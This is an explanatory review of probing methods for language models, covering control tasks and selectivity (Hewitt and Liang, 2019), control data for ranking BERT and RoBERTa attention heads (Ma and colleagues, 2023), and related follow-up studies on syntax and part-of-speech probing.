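# Do control tasks for probing work beyond syntax and Transformers?

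## Probes, control tasks and selectivity

Probing tests what information a language model's internal states carry. A researcher runs text through the model, records the states, and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy counts as evidence that the states carry the property. To check that evidence with a control task, the researcher trains the same classifier on the same states, but with labels that have no linguistic meaning, and compares the two scores. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check for two tasks from English syntax. Researchers still use it in nearly its original form. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tags in the MasakhaPOS dataset.

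### Representations and probes

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer of the model computes new vectors from those of the layer below. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a model whose representations depend on the whole sentence, so "play" gets a different vector in a baseball report than in a sentence about Broadway.

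A word type is a vocabulary entry, and a token is one occurrence of a type in a text. For example, "a dog and a cat" has five tokens but four types, because "a" occurs twice.

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model's weights, runs the model on text that linguists have annotated, and trains a classifier to predict the annotations from the representations alone. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences held out of training. Peters and colleagues probed ELMo this way using the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text whose 45 part-of-speech tags distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns. A linear classifier reached 97.3 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.8 from its second, close to the 97.3 to 97.8 of systems built for tagging. Since a linear classifier adds very little capacity, Peters and colleagues regarded the result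 as a direct test of the representations.

That reading assumes that a model's activations encode its syntactic knowledge and that small supervised classifiers can recover that knowledge linearly. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which still counts probing among the prominent approaches to syntax in large language models, states this assumption explicitly. A probing experiment can directly establish only a narrower claim, which Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, breaks into parts: the representation has features that predict the property; a specific family of functions, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use those features; and the predictions on new examples are better than those from a baseline representation. Changing the family of functions, the amount of training data or the baseline can therefore change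 the result even when the model stays the same.

### How a probe can learn the task itself

If a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a powerful enough classifier with enough labelled data can compute from it any label that it could have computed from the sentence itself. The classifier's success is therefore weak evidence about how the model has organised the information. Stanford NLP compares this to training a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

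A part-of-speech probe can score well from word identity alone. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave every word in the Penn Treebank its most frequent tag in the training data and got 89.9 per cent right. A probe that can identify a word from its vector and memorise each word's usual tag from the training labels can therefore reach about 90 per cent without any grammatical information.

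The blog post uses a toy language to show how this hides a gap in the model. Linguists divide the language's words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the model's representations take only two values, M and N, and do not distinguish R from S. A probe that receives only M or N will confuse R with S, which correctly reveals the gap. If the representation also carries each word's identity, the probe can learn from its labels which words are R and which are S. Its accuracy then rises and the gap disappears from the results, even though the model distinguishes R from S no better than before.

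Before 2019 the usual precaution was the random-model baseline, which runs the same probe on a model with random, untrained weights. Zhang and Bowman applied it to LSTMs, networks that read a text in order and update a running state at each word. Their probe scored 93.7 on part of speech with an untrained LSTM, and 96.9 with one trained as a bidirectional language model on 63 million sentences. On a harder task, with 1,327 labels for how each word can combine with its neighbours, the untrained network scored 85.4 and the trained one 93.1. So most of the score that seemed to reflect learned syntax could be reached with random weights.

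The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to one per cent. Part-of-speech accuracy with the untrained network fell to 74.5, below the 81.8 achieved by guessing each word's most common tag from the same data, while accuracy with the trained network was still 94.8. They suspected that a probe with plenty of labelled data memorises configurations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words from a network's state, and the untrained network did better at this than any trained one.

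The check shows a limitation of using an untrained model as the baseline. Such a model has learned no syntax, but it also makes word identity easier to recover than a trained model does, so its score does not cleanly measure how well a probe would do on the trained model by memorisation alone. A control task measures this on the trained model itself.

### The 2019 recipe

Hewitt and Liang construct each control task as the counterpart of one real task. For part-of-speech tagging the procedure runs as follows.

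1. Take the set of possible outputs from the real task, here the 45 tags, numbered 1 to 45.
2. For each word type *v* in the vocabulary, draw one output *C(v)* at random, independently of every other type. Hewitt and Liang draw from the tag frequencies in the corpus, so that each label is about as common in the control task as in the real one.
3. Relabel the corpus, giving every token of type *v* the output *C(v)* whatever its context.
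4. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A control task must have two properties, which the paper calls structure and randomness. Randomness means that each word type's output is chosen at random, so no model can have learned the mapping from its training text. Structure means that the output depends only on the word type, so the probe has something to learn. If each token instead got its own random label, a probe could memorise the training set but would do no better than chance on new sentences. With one label per type, a probe that identifies the word from its vector and remembers the label will be right on every word it saw in training, but it can only guess at the others, which limits control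 accuracy. Control accuracy therefore measures how well this probe, on this representation, can memorise a label for each word type.

Hewitt and Liang illustrate the recipe with two sentences, "The cat ran quickly." and "The dog ran after!"

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | end punctuation |
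| Control output | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Sentence 2 | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
| Real tag | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | end punctuation |
| Control output | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"Cat" and "dog" share a real tag because both are nouns, but their control outputs are 37 and 15. "Dog" shares its 15 with "quickly", an adverb. Knowing that "dog" is a noun therefore doesn't help a probe label it correctly. The probe must have seen "dog" with its label before. "Ran" gets 10 in both sentences and would get 10 in any other. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this rigidity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same output in a control task.

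The second control task is for dependency edges. In a dependency tree each word attaches to the word that governs it, its head: a subject attaches to its verb, an adjective to its noun. The real task is to predict, for each token, the position of its head in the sentence. (Hewitt and Liang score each prediction separately, so the predicted edges need not form a tree, and they leave out the root, which has no head within the sentence.) The possible outputs are positions 1 to *T* in a sentence of *T* tokens. A fixed number will not do as a control output, since position 12 does not exist in a sentence of eight words. Hewitt and Liang therefore draw for each word type, with equal probability, one of three behaviours that make sense at any length:

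- attach to self: every token of this type has itself as its head;
- attach to first: its head is the first token of the sentence;
- attach to last: its head is the last token.

Their example is "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday." In the real tree, "Committee", "hearing" and "Tuesday" all attach to "hold". In the control version, "Committee" attaches to itself, "hearing" to the full stop, and "Tuesday" to the opening "The". A probe has to identify the word, remember which of three behaviours it was assigned, and point to the right place. This is much less to memorise than one of 45 tags for each word, as in the part-of-speech control task, so a selectivity of 5 on dependency edges is not equivalent to a selectivity of 5 on part of speech. It is safer to compare probes on the same task.

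### What the experiments on ELMo found

In their main experiments, Hewitt and Liang used representations from the first layer of an ELMo model pre-trained on 5.5 billion words. They trained probes on up to 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank and measured accuracy on its held-out development set.

The probes differ in how much they can compute. For part of speech, the linear probe computes probabilities over the 45 tags as softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *h* is the word's vector, *A* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. MLP-1, a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, computes softmax(*W₂g*(*W₁h*)), where *g* sets negative values to zero. The hidden layer lets it combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot. MLP-2 has two hidden layers. Dependency edges involve pairs of words, so the simplest probe for them is bilinear. It scores position *j* as the head of word *i* with *hⱼᵀAhᵢ*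 and takes a softmax over all positions in the sentence. The MLP probes for this task compute each pair's score through hidden layers instead. By default, the hidden layers have 1,000 units.

The table gives accuracies under these default settings. It gives selectivities under three settings: the default, the default plus dropout at a rate of 0.4, and settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand with selectivity in mind. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's inputs or units during training.

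| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity, default | Selectivity, 0.4 dropout | Selectivity, hand-picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
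| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The running text of the paper gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe. In the paper's own table that figure belongs to the probe with dropout, and the default figure is 6.6.)

On part of speech, the linear probe and MLP-1 are a tenth of a point apart in accuracy but more than 21 points apart on the control task. Judged by accuracy alone, the probes would seem equivalent. MLP-1 is nearly as good at predicting arbitrary tags as at tagging English, and on dependency edges it does slightly better on the control task than on the real one, so its selectivity is negative. Even the simpler linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the arbitrary part-of-speech tags right.

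Low selectivity shows that a probe could have earned its score by memorising words, not that it did. MLP-1's 97.3 on part of speech may reflect exactly the information that the linear probe finds, but the control score removes the grounds for being confident that it does. Hewitt and Liang do not conclude that everyone should use the simplest probe. On dependency edges, MLP-1 beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points under default settings, and MLP probes remain the most accurate after tuning for selectivity. They take this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about syntactic trees.

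Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear and ten MLP-1 probes on part of speech. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", while the linear probes were better at recognising singular proper nouns. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang guess that an MLP detects the plural-looking ending and the proper-noun status separately and combines them, producing a distinction that the model may not have made. They present this as a hypothesis from reading through errors by hand, but it suggests what an unselective probe might be doing.

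### Which limits on a probe raise selectivity

If a probe memorises because it has spare capacity, restricting the probe should lower its accuracy more on the control task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang tried five kinds of restriction.

Narrowing the probe worked best. Limiting the hidden layer of MLP probes to 10 units for part of speech, or 50 for dependency edges, raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. The hand-picked MLP-1 for part of speech differs from the default only in its narrower hidden layer. Its accuracy was 0.1 points lower than the default's on the real task and 12.2 points lower on the control task. The equivalent for linear probes is to limit the rank of the matrix *A*, which is the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe can use.

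Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, especially for dependency edges, but only at the right strength, which the experimenters couldn't know in advance. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing each word separately, but it also significantly reduced accuracy on the real task for dependency edges. Stopping training early helped little with part of speech and somewhat more with MLP probes on dependency edges.

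Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it was unreliable for MLPs. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of both MLP probes on part of speech. Dropout is usually used to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and a memorised word list still works on test sentences if the same words appear, so there is no particular reason for dropout to discourage memorisation. The bilinear probe had a selectivity of 16.7 with plain dropout and 7.9 with Hewitt and Liang's hand-picked weight decay, with accuracies of 90.4 and 91.0. The paper's summary doesn't mention this exception to their claim that well-chosen settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases, and the advice against dropout therefore rests on the MLP results.

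### Comparing layers

Selectivity can also change the answer to a question about the model. Several studies, that of Peters and colleagues among them, had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the obvious conclusion was that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang ran their default probes on both layers, and also on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's context-free word vectors as input, which serves as a random-model baseline. These are the part-of-speech results:

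| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP-1 accuracy | MLP-1 selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of about 76 for the untrained network, 71 for the first layer and 65 for the second. Word identity gets harder to recover further from the input. The first layer may therefore be slightly better for tagging because word identity is easier to recover from it, without representing grammar any better. Stanford NLP says that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, and that they reopen the question of which layer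 represents grammar better, which accuracy seemed to have settled.

The comparison with the untrained network matters more to the case for control tasks. MLP-1 scores 97.0 on ELMo's second layer and 97.1 on random weights, so the random-model baseline alone would suggest that training added no information about parts of speech to the second layer. The linear probe's selectivity, however, is 10.8 points higher on the second layer than on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer cannot use word identity as probes on the untrained network do, and must draw on properties that emerged in training. This is a little strong, since the linear probe still recovered about 65 per cent of the control labels from that layer. But nearly equal accuracy with less access to word identity is good evidence that the probes also use other information, which the random-model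 baseline did not show.

The pattern is less consistent on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's advantage in selectivity as consistent across all probes, but the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. MLP-1 does favour the second layer, with a selectivity of 1.4 compared with −1.0 on the first. The reversal between layers is therefore well supported for part of speech but doubtful for dependency edges.

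These first experiments with control tasks all used recurrent models, which read a text in order and carry a running state. ELMo consists of two layers of LSTMs, one set running forwards through the sentence and another backwards, and the untrained baseline is also an LSTM. Transformers, the architecture of BERT and most language models since, use attention heads instead of a running state. These are components that assign a weight to each pair of positions in the text. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later used corrupted and mislabelled sentences to re-rank the attention heads of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, again mostly on English syntax.

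Control tasks are meant to separate what a model represents from what a probe or a memorised word pattern contributes. Hewitt and Liang first tried them on a single recurrent model. Do they still work when the property being studied isn't syntactic? And do they work on non-Transformer architectures beyond that one recurrent model?

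## Control data for ranking attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa

Ma and colleagues adapted control tasks to a kind of probing that trains no classifier. In a trained Transformer, they look for the attention heads that link words in a given grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. They score each head by how often its links match the annotations, then rank all the model's heads by score.

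Ranking attention heads involves no probe that could memorise labels, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address, but the model itself may have memorised which words tend to occur together. If "members" and "introduced" often appear near each other in BERT's training text, a head might link them for that reason alone, whether or not "members" is the subject of "introduced". Ma and colleagues report that many highly ranked heads in their experiments highlighted frequent word pairs regardless of syntax. Their control data are meant to give such heads a lower rank.

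### Four ways to score a head

For each word, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 and mixes the words' vectors in those proportions. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) used these weights to extract relations between words from every head of BERT and RoBERTa, and compared the relations with grammatical annotations. Some heads matched particular types of relation fairly well, but together the heads showed less syntactic knowledge than other tests had found in the same models.

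Ma and colleagues give each attention head the governing word of a relation (the headword) and derive a prediction of the other word (the dependent) in one of four ways:

- **Attention-as-classifier** picks the word that puts the most attention on the headword. If *aⱼᵢ* is the weight from word *j* to headword *i*, the prediction is the *j* with the largest *aⱼᵢ*.
- **Leave-one-out** masks the headword, runs the model again, and compares each word's attention weights before and after. The prediction is the word whose weights change most.
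- **Norm-as-classifier** works like attention-as-classifier but uses the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. A large weight on a short vector contributes little to a head's output, and the length takes account of that.
- **Leave-one-out-norm** makes the same replacement in the leave-one-out method.

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies the strongest-link rule to models like GPT-2, in which a word can attend only to itself and to earlier words. The paper therefore takes the larger of the two weights between a pair of words, one in each direction. When the model splits a word into pieces, the paper adds up the weights going to the pieces and averages the weights coming from them.

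A head's score for a relation is its top-3 accuracy, the percentage of examples in which the true dependent is among the head's three highest-ranked candidates. Ma and colleagues allow three candidates because the highest attention often falls on punctuation or on the separator symbols that BERT adds to its input.

### Corrupting a word or a label

The control data come in two kinds, both generated automatically from correctly annotated sentences. Random word substitution replaces one word of a syntactically related pair with a form of the same word that belongs to another part of speech, for example a verb with its noun. The sentence keeps roughly the same meaning but becomes ungrammatical, which the grammar checker LanguageTool confirms. Random label matching leaves the sentence unchanged but pairs the headword with a randomly chosen word that has no syntactic relation to it, and labels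 the two as if they were related.

The paper illustrates both with a sentence that begins "Influential members of the House Ways and Means Committee introduced legislation" and later mentions an agency that raises capital. The false pair in the last row of this table illustrates the method.

| Data | Wording | Pair labelled as verb and subject | What a subject head should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
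| Correct example | members … introduced legislation | introduced, members | link the pair |
| Random word substitution | members … introduction legislation | introduction, members | not link the pair |
| Random label matching | members … introduced legislation | introduced, capital | not link the pair |

Ma and colleagues then also score every head on the control data, and down-weight the heads that rank highly there. The paper gives no formula for this step. If it were a simple subtraction, as in selectivity, a head scoring 60 per cent on correct examples and 50 per cent on control examples would get 10, and would rank below a head scoring 50 and 15, which would get 35.

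It is debatable whether a good subject head should fail on the substituted sentence. A reader of "members … introduction legislation" will still take "members" as the intended subject, and a model that handles errors well might do the same. Penalising every head that links the two words could therefore exclude some heads that track subjects robustly, along with those that have memorised word pairs.

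Random label matching has a different weakness. A word picked at random from the sentence is unlikely to be one that often appears with the headword, so most of the false pairs are little help in detecting heads that have memorised word pairs. They may be more useful for detecting heads that give high weight to certain words regardless of the headword.

### Ordinary sentences and rare word pairs

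The experiments used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and the English data from CoNLL-2009, a shared task on parsing. They covered five relations: subject, object, nominal modifier, adverbial modifier and coreference. CoNLL-2009 supplied the annotations for the first four. Coreference links expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". For this relation, Ma and colleagues used the predictions of another model, SpanBERT. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) is 79.6 per cent on a standard coreference dataset, so some of the labels treated as correct must be wrong.

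To test the rankings, they measured how well the five highest-ranked heads for each relation recovered the dependents in the development set, a held-out part of CoNLL-2009. They also built a set of rare pairs from the development set by replacing each dependent with a word of the same part of speech that occurs with the headword fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. This keeps the grammatical relation the same while preventing memorised word pairs from helping.

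The table gives top-3 accuracy, averaged over the five heads and five relations, with no control data and with both kinds together.

| Model and scoring method | Ordinary, no controls | Ordinary, both controls | Rare pairs, no controls | Rare pairs, both controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, attention-as-classifier | 54.01 | 54.99 | 41.37 | 45.16 |
| BERT, norm-as-classifier | 56.90 | 58.00 | 40.27 | 48.75 |
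| BERT, leave-one-out | 51.73 | 52.98 | 54.40 | 60.38 |
| BERT, leave-one-out-norm | 46.50 | 48.06 | 58.68 | 77.13 |
| RoBERTa, attention-as-classifier | 55.03 | 56.89 | 37.11 | 39.26 |
| RoBERTa, norm-as-classifier | 58.33 | 60.83 | 42.52 | 48.35 |
| RoBERTa, leave-one-out | 56.69 | 58.74 | 70.03 | 74.84 |
| RoBERTa, leave-one-out-norm | 57.79 | 58.95 | 70.97 | 74.45 |

On ordinary examples, the controls raise accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.5 points, and Ma and colleagues claim only that they do no harm there. Even these small gains are slightly puzzling. Without controls, the top five heads are the ones with the highest accuracy on correct examples, so replacing some of them should not raise accuracy on similar examples. It can if the ranking and the test use different sentences, but then one would also expect occasional losses, whereas accuracy rose in all eight cases. The paper doesn't discuss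 this.

The gains on rare pairs are larger, averaging 9.17 points for BERT and 4.07 for RoBERTa. This is the best evidence in the paper because the rare pairs are real grammatical relations and were not used to lower any head's score, so the gains reflect more than the criterion that produced the ranking.

The average gain for BERT depends heavily on one scoring method, though. Leave-one-out-norm rose 18.45 points, from 58.68 to 77.13, while the other three methods gained 3.79, 8.48 and 5.98. Without leave-one-out-norm, the average gain would be 6.1 points, much closer to RoBERTa's. Most of the method's gain appears only when the two kinds of control data are combined. Word substitution alone raised the score to 61.51, and label matching alone raised it to 60.08. Because each score averages only five heads per relation, a few changes in the top five might account for the jump. The method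 gained only 3.48 points on RoBERTa, so the jump may be specific to BERT.

The scores without controls only partly support the idea that the top heads owe their accuracy to memorised word pairs. If they did, they should do worse when the pairs are rare. With attention-as-classifier, BERT falls from 54.01 on ordinary examples to 41.37 on rare pairs, and RoBERTa falls from 55.03 to 37.11. Norm-as-classifier shows similar falls. But both leave-one-out methods do better on rare pairs in both models, by about 13 points for RoBERTa, so memorised pairs don't seem to have inflated these scores. Perhaps masking a headword has more effect on an unexpected word. The leave-one-out methods supply two thirds of BERT's summed gain on rare pairs, so most of that improvement came from the methods with the weakest evidence of memorisation.

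Ma and colleagues also ran Hewitt and Liang's 2019 random control task as a comparison, with mixed results. On rare pairs, it lowered attention-as-classifier by 3.42 points for BERT and 3.14 for RoBERTa, but raised norm-as-classifier by 4.99 and 3.05. On ordinary examples, it lowered RoBERTa's leave-one-out-norm by 1.32 points. Adding it to the two new controls usually made the results slightly worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that the new controls are more robust, but they don't explain how they adapted a task designed for trained classifiers to attention heads that aren't trained on the labels. The comparison therefore shows little about how well the random control task works in its original setting.

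### Errors on corrupted examples

A lower score is better on corrupted examples, because a head that picks out the labelled pair is linking words it should leave unlinked. With both controls, accuracy on these examples fell by an average of 11.70 points for BERT and 12.69 for RoBERTa. Ma and colleagues interpret this as memorised word pairs having less influence.

The procedure itself produces a large part of the fall. They marked heads down for scoring well on substituted words and false labels, then tested the remaining heads on more data of the same kind. Even if the control data had nothing to do with memorisation, heads selected for low scores on one batch would tend to score low on another such batch. The fall does show that the effect of marking heads down carries over to the development set.

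A less circular comparison is to mark heads down with one kind of control data and test them on the other. With label matching as the only control, BERT's attention-as-classifier score on substituted words fell from 67.75 to 55.99, compared with 56.37 when word substitution was the control. Word substitution alone cut the score on false labels from 18.22 to 10.82, and label matching cut it to 10.83. The two controls seem to demote many of the same heads, even though word substitution damages the sentence and label matching changes only the annotation. This suggests that both respond to a shared property of those heads, which might be memorised word pairs or something else.

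The size of the scores matters too. These are averages over the four scoring methods, calculated from the paper's results:

| Test examples | BERT, no controls | BERT, both controls | RoBERTa, no controls | RoBERTa, both controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 52.3 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| Substituted words | 60.9 | 45.7 | 65.5 | 48.1 |
| False labels | 18.0 | 9.9 | 18.0 | 10.0 |

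Before any markdown, the top heads recovered the pair more often from ungrammatical sentences than from correct ones. The two sets may contain different mixes of examples, because many words, such as pronouns, have no form in another part of speech. Still, the result supports the complaint that these rankings are not very sensitive to grammar. After the markdown, the heads still linked the words in nearly half of the ungrammatical examples, so the controls weaken this behaviour but do not remove it.

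On false labels, the heads had little accuracy above chance to lose. Three random guesses in a sentence of 20 to 30 words would include any given word about 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The heads' accuracy started slightly above that range and ended at the bottom of it.

### Agreement between rankings

If two scoring methods both measure how well heads encode a relation, they should rank the heads in a similar order. Ma and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without controls, the correlations between classifier methods and leave-one-out methods were below 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. Ma and colleagues give these limits for methods in general, but each norm variant already correlated with its parent method at 0.61 or higher, often above 0.9.

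The controls raised the agreement between methods by 0.10 to 0.79 for BERT and by 0.14 to 0.53 for RoBERTa. The improvement was clearest among the top 15 per cent of heads, or about 22 of the 144. Earlier work had found that only a small set of heads matters for any one linguistic feature, so Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls help to find that set.

They also split the development set into nine subsets by sentence length, number of clauses and distance between the two words, and ranked the heads on each. The rankings from the subsets and the full set correlated with each other as follows.

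| Control data | Correlation between rankings |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Hewitt and Liang's random control task | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Word substitution and label matching | 0.75 to 0.96 |

This large improvement in stability is useful in practice, because a researcher who ranks heads on short sentences would like the ranking to hold for long ones, and without controls it mostly doesn't.

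But agreement does not show that the rankings are correct. Marking heads down may itself produce agreement, because it applies a similar penalty to the same heads whichever scoring method or subset is used. If the penalty is large, the rankings will converge even if it has nothing to do with syntax. Ma and colleagues do not report a test that could rule this out, such as marking heads down by arbitrary amounts, keeping those amounts fixed across methods and subsets, and measuring how much agreement rises.

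The layers of the top heads provide some outside support. With or without controls, most were in the middle layers, where earlier studies had also located syntax. Without controls, the scoring methods selected heads from the lowest layers more often. Ma and colleagues speculate that these heads respond to particular words, since the lowest layers are closest to the model's word vectors.

### Baselines that the experiments leave out

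Besides memorising word pairs, an attention head can rely on word position. An English subject often comes immediately before its verb, so a head that always links a verb to the preceding word will get many subjects right without tracking grammar. Word substitution doesn't change word order, so such a head would score about as well on "introduction" as on "introduced". The markdown might therefore demote it, but the result wouldn't distinguish it from a head that had memorised word pairs.

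Position does matter for other probes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested structural probes, which learn to recover a sentence's syntax tree from the distances between its word vectors. It put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", and found that the distance between the two words strongly affected accuracy, as did the depth at which a clause was nested.

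A fixed-position baseline deals with this directly. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) used four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had selected with such a baseline. A head qualified only if its strongest weight at a verb fell on the subject at least 10 per cent more often than always choosing the word before the verb would. Ma and colleagues report no such baseline, nor do they run their scoring methods on a model with untrained weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) included a similar check for a parser trained on attention weights and word vectors. The parser scored only 30 when the attention weights came from a BERT with pretrained word vectors but random weights elsewhere.

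A head that passes all these checks may still contribute little to the model's behaviour. Timkey and Linzen tested this with 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the subject and "made" suits the other noun. At the verb, they forced the four subject heads to attend only to the other noun. They measured the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches its behaviour when the subject is the only noun in the sentence, and 0 matches its behaviour when the other noun is the only one. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the subject.

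Redirecting the subject heads also had to have more effect than redirecting four random heads. Timkey and Linzen checked this by resampling the sentences and the random heads 100,000 times, and set the threshold for a specialised effect at 5 per cent. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 per cent of the samples when measured by the paired continuations, and in 3.5 per cent when measured by the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. Only the second result meets the threshold. The model may also hold information about the subject elsewhere, or the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

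This experiment covers one construction in one small model, and its heads did not come from a ranking corrected with control data. It doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' results, but it limits what they can mean by "contributive" heads, their term for the heads that a good ranking should put first. In their leave-one-out methods, they mask a word and observe the head. They never disable or redirect a head to see how the model's predictions change, so their rankings show at most which heads track a relation.

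### Stated limits

The abstract describes the controls as effective on different models, probing methods and syntactic features. The paper's limitations section is more cautious, and names four gaps:

- All four scoring methods use attention, and the controls may not work with other families of probes.
- The experiments cover five relations in English, and the results may not hold for other relations or languages.
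- BERT and RoBERTa are the only models. Both are Transformers of nearly the same design, and a model without attention heads would need some other component to score.
- The experiments do not extend to other language tasks, such as natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), translation and summarisation.

Of the five relations tested, coreference comes closest to going beyond syntax. Ma and colleagues count it as a syntactic relation, but working out whom "she" refers to often takes meaning and context as well as grammar. The accuracy results are averages over all five relations, so they don't show whether the controls worked as well for coreference as for subjects and objects. Coreference also still provides a pair of words to corrupt or mislabel, which has no obvious equivalent in inference, translation or summarisation.

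## The view that the recipe works for any model and task

Ma and colleagues needed attention heads to score, annotated word pairs to corrupt, and a grammar checker to confirm the corruption. The 2019 recipe needs much less, so it can seem that anyone could use it to build a control task for any model and any set of labels, without knowing how the model works or what the labels mean.

This view is best treated as a reading of the recipe rather than anyone's stated position. Ma's Dartmouth dissertation, *Mitigating Safety Issues in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), comes close to it. Its abstract proposes to make interpretation methods more consistent and robust with "small, heuristically constructed control datasets", which suggests that rules of thumb are enough to build the data. But a rule of thumb can still depend on knowing the task. For example, the 2023 paper's rule for choosing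 false subjects uses the grammatical annotations to exclude every word that really is related to the verb.

### What the recipe needs

The claim is better supported for models than for tasks. To build a control task, a researcher needs a corpus, a set of possible labels and a source of random numbers. Hewitt and Liang derive the control labels only from the words and their random behaviours *C(v)*. The model is used only afterwards, to produce a vector of *d* numbers for each word. The probe trains in the same way whether those numbers came from an LSTM, a Transformer or an untrained network, so the same relabelled corpus can be used with any number of models.

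A researcher can calculate the control ceiling, the highest accuracy any probe could reach on the control task, before running a model. It is the share of held-out tokens whose type also occurs in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95 per cent of held-out tokens have types that occur in the training data and a guess is right 10 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 95 + 0.5 (10 per cent of the remaining 5), or 95.5 per cent.

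The recipe treats a task's labels as a list of numbered outputs. The only statistical choice is the probabilities with which to draw them, and according to Hewitt and Liang, this choice is not critical. So building a control requires no linguistics if the task gives each word one label from a fixed list. The control for dependency edges required some thought because the random behaviours had to make sense in sentences of any length, so the claim is weaker for tasks than for models.

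Five later studies show how much of the recipe other researchers had to change. All five control tasks concern grammar, and all the models are Transformers.

### Part of speech in other languages and models

The recipe for part-of-speech tagging carries over to other models and languages with hardly any changes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* followed the 2019 recipe unchanged, giving each word type a random tag. It tested seven models trained to fill in hidden words, on six languages: Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 units. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end.

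The paper links the poor result for Igbo to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data, and notes that earlier taggers also did worse on Igbo. That is plausible, but selectivity can also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the model. If the held-out text in one language repeats more of the training vocabulary, the control ceiling is higher and selectivity tends to be lower.

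The same study did not extend the recipe to its other two tasks, classifying news articles by topic and finding names that may span several words. A random label for each word type doesn't obviously fit either task, so the study compared its probes with untrained models instead.

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) used a control task as a preliminary check on its probe. The models were RoBERTa and its multilingual counterpart XLM-R, which, like BERT, read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting it word by word. Each word was randomly assigned one of 17 labels, to match the 17 part-of-speech tags in the data. The probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, averaged 96 per cent on the real tags and 63 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 33 points.

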